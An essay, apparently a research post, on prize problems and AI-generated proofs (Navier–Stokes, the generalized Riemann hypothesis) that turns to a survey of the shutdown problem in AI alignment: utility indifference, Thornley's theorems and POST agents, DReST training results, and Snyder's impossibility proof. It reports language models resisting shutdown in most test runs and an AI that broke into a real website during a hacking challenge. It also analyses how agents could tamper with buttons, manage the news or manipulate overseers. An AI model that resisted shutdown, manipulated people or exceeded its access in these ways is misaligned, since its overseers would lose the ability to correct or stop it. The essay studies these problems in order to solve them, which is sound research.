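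*Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022) is the official description of the problem and dates from 2000. It asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Fefferman offers the choice "to give reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

| Statement | Fluid | Outside force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fills all of space | none | every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth for ever |
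| B | repeats in a regular pattern | none | the same |
| C | fills all of space | a smooth one of the solver's choice | for some start and some force, no smooth flow lasts for ever |
| D | repeats in a regular pattern | a smooth one of the solver's choice | the same |

Blowup under an outside force is therefore enough. The negation of A is blowup with f = 0, which would also prove C, since zero is an allowed force. But a proof of C that uses a specially built nonzero force would leave A open.

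OpenAI took this route. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems and, on 1 September, set a new model to work on all the open ones. Its agents had a Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours, and formalising it in Lean took another 17. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI says it has proved C and D and won't claim the prize.

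The method goes back to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years on forced blowup. On 7 September Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with a great deal of help from AI, released a version of it for fluids without friction, less than a day before OpenAI's announcement. They and the company dispute the credit. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explained the idea by writing the law of motion as N(u) = f. Start with a smooth flow u₁ and the force f₁ that produces it. Then add a much finer ripple u₂, chosen so that

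N(u₁ + u₂) − N(u₁) ≈ 0.

The ripple then nearly sustains itself, and the force needs only a tiny correction. This step is repeated with ever finer ripples that start ever closer to the moment of blowup. If the ripples are large enough and the corrections small enough, the flow blows up in the limit while the force stays smooth.

Most experts had been thinking about the equation without a force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that "the most important problem is unsolved." Córdoba defended the forced version, arguing that every real fluid is under some outside force, but the force in this proof is nothing like gravity. On 17 September three mathematicians proved that the blowup disappears without the force, so the method can't be extended to the unforced problem.

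Ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup with no force, again with heavy use of AI. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) outlines their quite different strategy. They computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved rigorously that an exact solution lies close to it. This answered the question most experts had cared about, although OpenAI's result had already satisfied the official wording.

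Fefferman could easily have made the prize match the question by setting the force to zero in C and D as well as in A and B, and experts could have recommended this in 2000. This failure was milder than the case of Mercury's orbit, where nobody could have known in advance which rules to keep. But a looser description would not have been safer. In an annual report, the Clay Mathematics Institute informally described the problem as showing that the equations have a unique, well-behaved solution. Anyone who took that description as the prize's terms would have been trying to prove something false.

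### When proofs are cheap

Along with the Navier–Stokes results, Tao reported that Alpöge had used an internal AI model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. It dates from 1859 and was on both Hilbert's list and the Clay Institute's. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean. After a first look, Tao thought it used the full strength of modern number theory, and he expected people to need some time to digest it. When he wrote, other mathematicians were still checking the proof and trying to extract its strategy, so they couldn't yet explain how it worked.

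In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two meanings of "proof". One is a chain of steps that a machine can check. The other is an argument that people can follow, connect with what they already know and use elsewhere. The two nearly always came together, because nobody could construct a huge chain of valid steps without grasping the ideas behind it. AI systems can now produce the first without the second, which De Toffoli and Duede call an answer rather than a solution. They quote the Clay Institute, which wanted a proof about Navier–Stokes because a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

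They also point out that when somebody announces a major insight with an incomplete proof, others may be unable either to rely on the result or to get credit for completing the proof. This is perhaps the more common problem in agent foundations, where people have had strong intuitions for years about objects they can't define.

Tao calls solving famous problems "only a proxy goal" for developing understanding and insight. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) had warned on social media of an AI solution to Navier–Stokes that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". On this view, target prizes used to work because the work of finding a proof reliably produced understanding too. A sponsor who offers a prize for a proof today may get only the proof, and if that is all the sponsor wants, it might be simpler to pay for the computing directly.

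Mathematicians can come to understand an AI's proof if good people work at it. OpenAI's models also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, Subhash Khot's conjecture about how hard it is to find even roughly optimal solutions to certain problems. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson describes how the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with Khot, several other specialists and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and was soon giving two-hour lectures on it. But these people had spent much of their careers on the subject, and a field with a few dozen researchers has fewer such people to spare.

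STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules because of this gap. Its program committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now limits authors to five submissions and requires a video for each in which an author explains the work. This makes explaining the work a separate requirement, and a prize sponsor could do the same by withholding part of the money until somebody other than the winner can teach the proof.

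Some invented numbers show how making proofs easier to find affects P2. Suppose that settling a question is worth 100 to a field, 40 for the answer and 60 for the ideas people learn along the way. If finding a proof takes resources valued at 80, whoever supplies the question has made the field 20 better off. If a machine finds the proof using resources valued at 1 and people still learn the ideas, the question is worth 99. If they get only the answer, it is worth 39 until somebody extracts the ideas.

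In both cases the question is worth more than before, because the effort of answering it no longer offsets most of the gain. This makes P2 more plausible as a claim about which contribution is scarce, but less plausible as a claim that little work remains, since checking that the theorem is the right one and learning from its proof are now separate jobs. The numbers also hold only if the question is good, because a precise version of a bad question takes just as little effort to answer but is worth about as little as its answer.

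### What carries over to agent foundations

There is little public record of what AI systems have done on agent foundations problems in 2026. The conjecture about natural latents has a computer-checked proof from this year, but the check doesn't show how much of the proof an AI produced, because proof checkers accept work from both people and machines. This conjecture and Wyeth's problems about programs that halt are exact and fairly self-contained. The Millennium problems are too, which made it easy for OpenAI to give them to its agents as a batch. Nobody can give an AI the problem of embedded agents in that form. If AI systems work through the exact problems on the field's lists, the remaining ones will mostly be problems nobody knows how to state, and the premise that researchers don't know what to ask will be true of more of the field than it is now.

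The natural latents conjecture shares the weakness of Fefferman's statement C. It requires only that the error grow by no more than some fixed multiple, and the first computer-checked proof met that requirement with a multiple of 1,771. If ε is a thousandth of a bit, this allows up to 1.77 bits of remaining uncertainty about the latent, which is more than the uncertainty about a coin toss. The later multiple of 96 lowers the limit to less than a tenth of a bit, and the 1.82 that Harwood and Gillen's searches suggested would lower it to about two thousandths. The proof with 1,771 would have won a prize for the conjecture as worded, although people who want to use the theorem need a much smaller multiple.

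Loosely worded entries also make it harder to catch an AI system that cheats. 4gravitons points out that a system is liable to cheat on a problem it can't solve, and cites one that responded to an impossible hacking challenge by breaking into a real website. In mathematics, a proof checker catches most such cheating. A system asked for "a satisfactory account of embedded agency" could produce hundreds of fluent pages, and a sponsor would have no checker to run on them.

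In the successful cases, mathematicians had a settled standard of proof and something to test a new definition against. Hilbert and Ackermann had already defined formulas and validity exactly, so only "procedure" still needed a definition. Once Church and Turing had each supplied one, people could prove that the two definitions agreed. Fluid dynamicists saw within days what statement C had allowed, and could specify the remaining problem by setting f to zero. The Yang–Mills committee could write stronger tests because physicists have calculated with the theory for decades and know a great deal about what a correct version must predict.

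Agent foundations can use the standard of proof from mathematics, but it has far fewer agreed cases to test a definition against. One of those cases is the choice between five and ten dollars, and a program with no theory behind it can pass that test.

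## The shutdown problem: its statement and the theorems about it

Researchers working on the shutdown problem have more to test their ideas against. Its statement is a short list of requirements. More than once, a proposed design has seemed to meet them until a small numerical example showed where it failed.

### The worry

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose motives nobody is sure about. Someone keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI could still misbehave, but it would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

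Such an AI can pursue almost any goal better while it is running, so it needn't hate people or fear death to resist being shut down. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The AI also has a reason to resist changes to its goals. Suppose an agent maximises U and learns that its programmers meant to give it some other goal. It still has a reason to stop them from correcting the mistake, because the correction would lead to less U.

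Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reject two quick repairs. The first is to penalise the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil. The second is to leave the agent unsure of its goal, so that it has a reason to listen. Suppose it tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and the programmers plan to express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

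There is some evidence of this behaviour in real systems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to deactivate them. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, managed to carry on in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

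Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that this first study used a single task with little at stake. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, all three did so. The first study therefore shows that models can resist shutdown, but it is weak evidence that they would do so to protect a catastrophic plan. Tests on a wider range of tasks would help, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) is an attempt to turn any trajectory, or sequence of an agent's actions, into a shutdown test.

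### Five requirements

Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function U whose maximiser meets five requirements:

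1. It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

"Corrigibility" uses shutdown, the crudest form of correction, as a small model of corrigibility. Soares and his coauthors didn't expect anyone to attach a shutdown button of this kind to a real system.

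The obvious way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Normal work is worth 10 to the agent if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will. At a cost of 1, the agent can cut that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. If shutting down after a press is worth s, its options are worth

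work normally: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5s
prevent a press: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1s
cause a press: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9s

The agent prevents the press if s is below 7.75, causes it if s is above 10.25, and leaves the button alone in between. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent will accept a loss to prevent the press if s is too low, and to cause it if s is too high. The safe range shrinks as the agent loses less by interfering. If it loses only 0.1, the range runs from 9.775 to 10.025. The range also moves when the agent's circumstances change, since an agent that wins the lottery has more to lose by shutting down. No value of s that the programmers choose in advance can stay within the range through such changes.

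### Utility indifference

Armstrong's idea was to adjust the reward for shutting down so that the agent never cares which way things go. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, a is the agent's first action, o is what it then observes, b is its second action, and

U(a, o, b) = U_N(a, o, b) if nobody presses the button,
U(a, o, b) = U_S(a, o, b) + f(a) if somebody does.

The correction term is

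f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a],

where E[U_N | no press; a] is the value of U_N that the agent expects after action a if nobody presses the button. The first part of f compensates the agent for what it would have achieved, and the second takes away what it expects to get from shutting down.

Suppose s is 1 in the example. Without the correction, the agent would then prevent the press. If the agent works normally, f is 10 − 1 = 9, so a press gives it 1 + 9 = 10, the same as no press. If it interferes in either direction, it gets 9 without a press, and f falls to 8, so a press gives it 1 + 8 = 9. Normal work is therefore worth 10 and interference 9, whatever the chance of a press. Since f depends only on the agent's first action, the agent can no longer change it after a press, so it maximises U_S and shuts down.

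Soares and colleagues prove that this method fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop on a shutdown command takes a little extra work and lowers U_N from 10 to 9. If the machines carry on after a press, U_S is −1,000. For the careless design, the correction term is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so a press gives the agent −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. The careless design is therefore worth 10 and the careful one 9, and the agent chooses the careless one. The correction cancels the agent's loss from a failed shutdown, however terrible the consequences, so the agent won't give up any U_N to prevent one. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but that its agents still act as if they had false beliefs and may take bad gambles as a result.

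A coin toss illustrates the other, stranger failure. U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch, or it can build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The corrected utility of any first action equals the agent's expected U_N given that the button is not pressed. If the agent watches, that is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value is 10 and the agent builds the arm.

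Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. The arm is harmless, but an agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever it got bad news, so that people would press the button for it. It would also have a reason to remove anything that might trigger a shutdown after good news. So utility indifference can violate the second and third requirements as well, even though the agent never gives anything up directly to change the chance of a press.

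*Corrigibility* suggests that some kind of counterfactual reasoning might solve the news problem. The machinery problem looks harder to fix, because the method relies on compensation. The fourth and fifth requirements are also in tension. An agent that put protecting its shutdown behaviour above everything else would use all its resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. Even U_S is hard to write. An agent halfway through constructing a building shouldn't drop whatever its cranes are carrying, but if it may keep running to make things safe, somebody has to specify when it must stop.

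Later researchers have used other tests. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt count an agent as solving a shutdown problem if the human's expected utility isn't negative. They treat the agent as shut down only if any sub-agents have shut down too. The 2015 requirements concern the agent's incentives, but an agent could pass this test with a slight incentive to tamper with the button, provided the human did well enough on average.

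### The trouble without expected utility

Soares and colleagues proved their results for expected-utility maximisers. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) shows that the same problem arises under much weaker assumptions, so building another kind of agent may not avoid it. Thornley drops the requirements about helpers and successors and keeps only three: the agent must shut down when the button is pressed, not interfere with the button, and otherwise be competent.

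Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. These actions change nothing except the chance of a press. The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
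- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of whichever outcome it prefers.
- Moving probability between outcomes it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Under these conditions, an agent reliably tries to prevent the button press if it prefers to keep running, and to cause it if it prefers to shut down. The agent is therefore safe only if it has no preference between the two.

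The second theorem shows how rarely an agent can be indifferent about when it shuts down. It adds the assumption of completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. For example, suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find between zero and five of them in either a short life or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short life and two in a long one, it must prefer four in a short life to two in a long one. So for each long life, there is at most one short life that it considers exactly as good. It can therefore be indifferent in at most 6 pairs, and in the other 30 or more it has a preference about when it shuts down.

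Interfering with a button usually takes resources, but the third theorem shows that a patient agent, one that will accept less now to get more later, can be willing to use them. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover nothing now and 101 facts at the next step than 50 facts now and none at the next step, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down straight after finding the 50 facts or one empty step later. Then it prefers finding nothing now, avoiding shutdown and getting its 101 facts to finding 50 facts and shutting down. It will therefore put everything it could have used to find the 50 facts into preventing shutdown. More patient agents will give up more, and an agent with no patience isn't very useful.

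Thornley treats the theorems as a guide to design. A safe agent must violate at least one of their conditions, so researchers can ask, for each condition, whether they could train a useful agent to violate it and whether that would help. Utility indifference violates the condition that preferences don't depend on the available options, and has the faults described above.

Training the agent to dislike tampering breaks another condition, but the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it met in training. It could still build a decoy button, make threats or talk people out of pressing the button. On a first pass through the conditions, Thornley found none for which the answer to both questions was clearly yes.

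Thorstad thinks the request to shut down matters and that the first theorem leaves it out. Thorstad's dog wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. In the same way, an artificial agent might want to keep running until a person asks it to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also mind ignoring it. Thornley replies in effect that we can't count on building agents that care about the right things. Thorstad accepts that agents, like the dog, won't always do what we want, but says of the dog that "he will not eat me", and thinks an agent's disobedience is likewise a long way from causing a catastrophe after an urgent warning.

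The two sides disagree about how badly training is likely to go wrong, not about the proof. Thorstad's agents break one of the theorem's conditions because they care about people's wishes.

### Giving up completeness

Thornley chose to drop the completeness condition, which people seem to violate all the time. You might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always take mint with chips over plain mint. No set of utilities can represent this, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, while mint with chips would need a higher utility than plain mint.

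Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes that agents have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly an agent's whole life, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST agent prefers a long life with more facts to an equally long life with fewer, but it has no preference between a short life and a long one, however many facts are at stake. "No preference" here means only that the agent chooses at random, so people can train for it and test it.

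Thornley argues that such an agent would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent never thinks any action makes a particular length strictly impossible. It therefore always chooses between gambles over the same set of lengths, where another principle applies. If an ice cream seller spins a wheel to decide your flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours, you wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. From POST and some conditions of this sort, Thornley derives Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths.

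Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about paperclips, which is as badly aligned as one could ask for. It has two options:

| Option | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Chance of a long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% |

Allowing shutdown gives an expected 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips, and resisting gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an ordinary maximiser resists. The neutral agent compares the options separately for each lifespan. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip rather than 0 in a short life and 3 rather than 2 in a long one, so the agent allows it.

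When one option is better for one length and worse for another, Neutrality doesn't determine which the agent should choose. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. For each option, the agent works out the expected utility for each length and adds up the results, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose it can make its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Summed over the two lengths, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. It behaves like someone who is convinced they can't change when they will die, and who would therefore still save for old age but wouldn't go to the doctor.

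### Where the neutral agent still fails

The argument that neutral agents allow shutdown assumes that resisting uses some of their resources. Thornley thinks it almost always does, even if only time and energy. One exception is an agent that happens to build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down.

Managing the news is harder to rule out. In one of Thornley's examples, a coin toss decides whether there is any more money to make. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will fend off shutdown if the result is good. With the robot, the agent still expects $2 in a short life, but what it expects in a long life rises from $2.50 to $3.33. The agent builds the robot if it is free, but not if it costs $1, which lowers the two figures to $1 and $2.33. By the adding-up rule, any price above about 42 cents would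 stop it. People therefore have to keep such arrangements expensive, whereas any cost, however small, was enough to deter the paperclip agent.

Neutral agents are also reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will make another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99 per cent chance of still running if it is honest and a 1 per cent chance if it steals. The user can expect $100 from honest work and $3 from theft. But the neutral agent steals, because theft earns more both if the agent stops running ($2 rather than $1) and if it continues ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it to care about the law.

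Thorstad makes a broader complaint about the same feature. People often want an agent to last longer because it can do more good. If pressing a button would let an agent collect a huge number of extra coins, a maximally neutral agent still presses it only half the time, so the loss can be arbitrarily large. Some of that loss is intended, since the original worry was about an agent that extends its life to collect more coins. But an agent can also extend its life by doing good work, so that its user wants to keep it running. Thornley doesn't count that as resisting shutdown, but a neutral agent has no reason to extend its life that way either.

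Another objection is that people could exploit agents with incomplete preferences by offering a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leave it paying for something it could have had for free. An agent that noticed this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to such a plan irrational, but an engineer only needs to be able to build an agent that does it.

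The requirement about sub-agents, which Thornley dropped from the 2015 list, is still a problem. A reply posted under *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee anything about sub-agents. An agent that copies itself makes neutral copies, and making non-neutral ones would take a training process that people could watch for. So the protection depends on what takes little effort and what people can easily notice, as does the protection against managing the news.

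### Training such agents

In 2025, Thornley and colleagues tested the idea on very simple agents in small grids. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, published larger experiments in April 2026 in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their method, DReST, runs the agent through the same environment 32 times and pays it less for a length it has already chosen often. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. The reward for a coin of value c is

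λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where i is the number of the current run, n is how many earlier runs had the length the agent has now chosen, k is how many lengths are on offer, m is the most it could collect in a life of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen a short life eight times and a long one twice. An even split would have been five each. Another short life multiplies its reward by 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a long one by 0.9⁻³, or about 1.37. Dividing by m means that long lives don't pay better just because they have more coins in them.

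In one grid, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it presses a button, which gives it a third step. The most valuable coin it can reach is worth 2 if it doesn't press the button and 4 if it does. The ideal agent presses the button half the time and collects the most valuable coin it can reach in either case.

Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on grids like this with two standard methods and tested them on new grids. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly even choice between lengths, the networks scored 0.75 and 0.77. They also collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length than networks trained on an ordinary reward, by 11 per cent with one method and 18 per cent with the other. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected that. But this measure doesn't count the coins a network misses by choosing a shorter life when a longer one offers more, which is the loss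 Thorstad complains about.

They then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offered the best and worst short lives and the best and worst long lives for some task. Before training, Qwen put 99.5 per cent of its probability on the long lives and Llama put 79 per cent. After training, on 500 prompts about new tasks, those figures were 49 and 50 per cent. Both models also almost always avoided the worst options.

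The more important test used 500 further prompts, with choices that the models had not seen in training. A model could make a longer life more likely. Doing so raised its expected score but lowered its score for each length of life, as resisting shutdown did for the paperclip agent.

| Result on the 500 prompts | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
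| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

A model that always took its most likely option would now almost never influence shutdown, but one that sampled from its probabilities would still do so about a quarter of the time. Neutrality requires that it never do so. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model was told explicitly that it could influence a human overseer, and training cut the rate from 91 to 47 per cent.

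Cullen and colleagues also checked whether the models had just learned to avoid anything related to shutdown. Qwen had not, since it favoured influencing shutdown when that gave a better score for each length, and was close to indifferent when doing so carried no penalty. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when that was better for every length, so it seems to have learned a cruder rule. Both models are small and were only answering multiple-choice questions, so the results show that the training can generalise a little, but not that it would hold for an agent with real opportunities to resist.

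### A circle of preferences

Thornley's thief and the agent that builds a mechanical arm both make choices that look foolish. Maximilian Snyder, who won a prize in the same contest as Thornley, proved that this isn't just bad design. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* concerns two conditions that one might want any safe agent to meet:

- Sane pure bets: if two actions lead to the same probability of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.
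- Weak indifference: if one action has higher expected utility than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers it.

The second condition means that the agent won't sacrifice utility just to change the chance of shutdown. The numbers below are an illustration and not Snyder's own. Write each action as (probability of shutdown; utility if shut down; utility if not):

A = (0.9; 10; 0)
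B = (0.9; 1; 11)
C = (0.1; 0; 10)
D = (0.1; 11; 1)

- A and B have the same probability of shutdown. A's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and B's is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers A to B.
- B is better than C in both cases, 1 against 0 and 11 against 10. By weak indifference, it prefers B to C.
- C and D have the same probability of shutdown. C's expected utility is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and D's is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. By sane pure bets, it prefers C to D.
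- D is better than A in both cases, 11 against 10 and 1 against 0. By weak indifference, it prefers D to A.

So the agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Whichever action it picks, it would rather have picked another. Snyder shows that one can construct a case like this for any non-trivial utility function, so every solution has to give up at least one of the two conditions.

One can use the four actions to see what each design gives up, by working out the score each rule assigns:

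| Rule | A | B | C | D | Preferences it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected utility | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 | B over C, D over A |
| Utility indifference | 0 | 11 | 10 | 1 | A over B |
| Neutrality+ | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 | A over B, C over D |

The ordinary maximiser does not satisfy weak indifference, which is why it interferes with the button. An agent with utility indifference considers only what happens if nobody presses the button, so it prefers B to A even though the button will probably be pressed. Neutrality+ adds the two outcomes regardless of which is more likely.

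Programmers can give the outcomes unequal weights under Neutrality+, but the result still holds. If the shutdown outcome has weight w and the other has weight 1 − w, the agent prefers A to B only if w is above 0.55, and C to D only if w is below 0.45.

Perhaps sane pure bets is the right condition to drop. A commenter on *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes an AI that has two ways to bring the chance of shutdown close to zero. One is to change people's values so that they stop worrying about its plans. The AI can then start sooner and gain more utility, so sane pure bets requires it to choose this option, but a corrigible system should refuse. The commenter concludes that the conditions need to refer to what would have happened otherwise, in this case whether people would have pressed the button if the AI had not changed their values. Soares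 and colleagues had suggested the same kind of reasoning as a fix for managing the news.

### Rival approaches

Some researchers would rather relax the requirements. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving AI systems the goal of shutting down. A dangerous system that could reach its own off-button would press it, so the goal works as a tripwire. This deliberately breaks the rule that an agent should not cause its button to be pressed, and Soares and colleagues had warned that such agents might manipulate people into shutting them down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this danger isn't so serious. Thorstad drops the same rule, arguing that an agent about to cause a catastrophe ought to encourage people to shut it down.

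*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps all three of Thornley's requirements but treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a human. The human sends a message that conveys both preferences among acts and whether the machine should shut down. The machine aims to satisfy the human's preferences, and it can obey, block its shutdown or cause it. With "non-Archimedean" utilities, no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another.

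A ranking of that kind is central to a more detailed rival. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the agent's single reward with five, in strict order of priority:

1. deferring to people
2. preserving their access to the off-switch
3. telling the truth
4. having a low impact on the world
5. doing the task, for a reward that can't exceed a fixed limit

The weights are far enough apart that gains lower on the list can't make up for a loss higher up. If each reward were 0 or 1, for example, weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 would work, since the last four add up to only 15. In the version of utility indifference that Soares and colleagues analysed, the correction term cancelled any penalty for machines that ignored a shutdown command. In Nayebi's design, no correction cancels the loss, and because the task reward is limited, no task can outweigh it.

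Nayebi proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in a one-round game where a machine with incomplete information decides whether to let a human switch it off. A further theorem covers imperfectly trained agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves. If the agent's estimate of each reward has a mean squared error of at most ε, and its planning falls at most ε short of optimal, the probability that it breaks any safety rule stays below a definite bound.

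This agent violates Thornley's condition that it not care about tampering with the button, so it faces Thornley's doubt that anyone can tell how general a trained aversion is. Nayebi's bound helps somewhat if people can measure ε in the situations that matter. But the average error in training can be low even if the error is large for a trick that never came up, such as a decoy button.

Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can modify an agent in any way, no program can decide in every case whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be unsolvable. The question is decidable over a fixed number of steps, and Nayebi describes a randomised test that answers it in a reasonable time.

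## Whether a well-posed unsolved problem counts as progress

Eleven years after Soares and colleagues stated the shutdown problem, researchers have proved a good deal about it but don't agree on a solution. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, which introduced a contest held in 2022 and 2023 on this problem and one other, says that progress on them "would be meaningful advances for the field". Some people go further and think that merely having such a problem shows that a pre-paradigmatic field is making progress.

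But any field can produce problems. If the shutdown problem counts as progress, it should do some things that a vague worry about uncontrollable machines could not:

- Newcomers can work on it without consulting the people who posed it.
- Results build on one another.
- People can show that a bad proposal is bad.
- An answer would bear on the worry that led to the problem.

A chess problem could pass every test here except the one about the original worry, so that one matters most.

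### What newcomers could do

The contest organisers mainly wanted entrants new to alignment research, and they received 118 entries on the two problems. Thornley and Snyder both won prizes for theorems that use little besides the 2015 paper and ordinary decision theory. Another winner, Elliot Nelson, proposed giving an agent a reason to want shutdown by having it expect people to correct its beliefs about its goal and then switch it back on. Nelson also saw that this fails when the agent is already certain of its goal, because it then expects no such correction and has much less to gain from shutting down.

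Other researchers have since adopted the statement almost unchanged. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* starts from Thornley's three requirements and builds a different kind of agent to meet them. *ShutdownMod*, which is about testing AI systems rather than proving theorems, cites the same theoretical papers.

Other evidence suggests that the problem wasn't ready for newcomers. When the contest opened, seven years after the original paper, the organisers knew of only a handful of serious attempts at either problem. They invited entrants to define the shutdown problem "more rigorously or more empirically", which suggests it was not yet well posed. One organiser conceded that nobody had yet made corrigibility precise enough for quantifiable grading. Soares, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, was one of the judges, so newcomers could start without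 the original authors but still needed one of them to assess their work.

### How far the results connect

Soares's comment on Snyder's impossibility proof, in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, is the best argument that results accumulate. Soares expected the proof to help sort proposals by which of its two conditions each one gives up and why. Soares added that impossibility results "have a history of revealing paths forwards", because they show which constraints matter.

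Stating a problem precisely has led to new work at least once. The theorems of Soares and colleagues and of Thornley all assume that the agent has complete preferences. Thornley proposed dropping that assumption and building agents that are neutral about when they shut down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* tested a method for training this neutrality on simple agents in a single gridworld. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* then extended the method to unfamiliar grids and to language models. Without the theorems, there would have been little reason to train an agent to choose at random how long it runs before shutting down.

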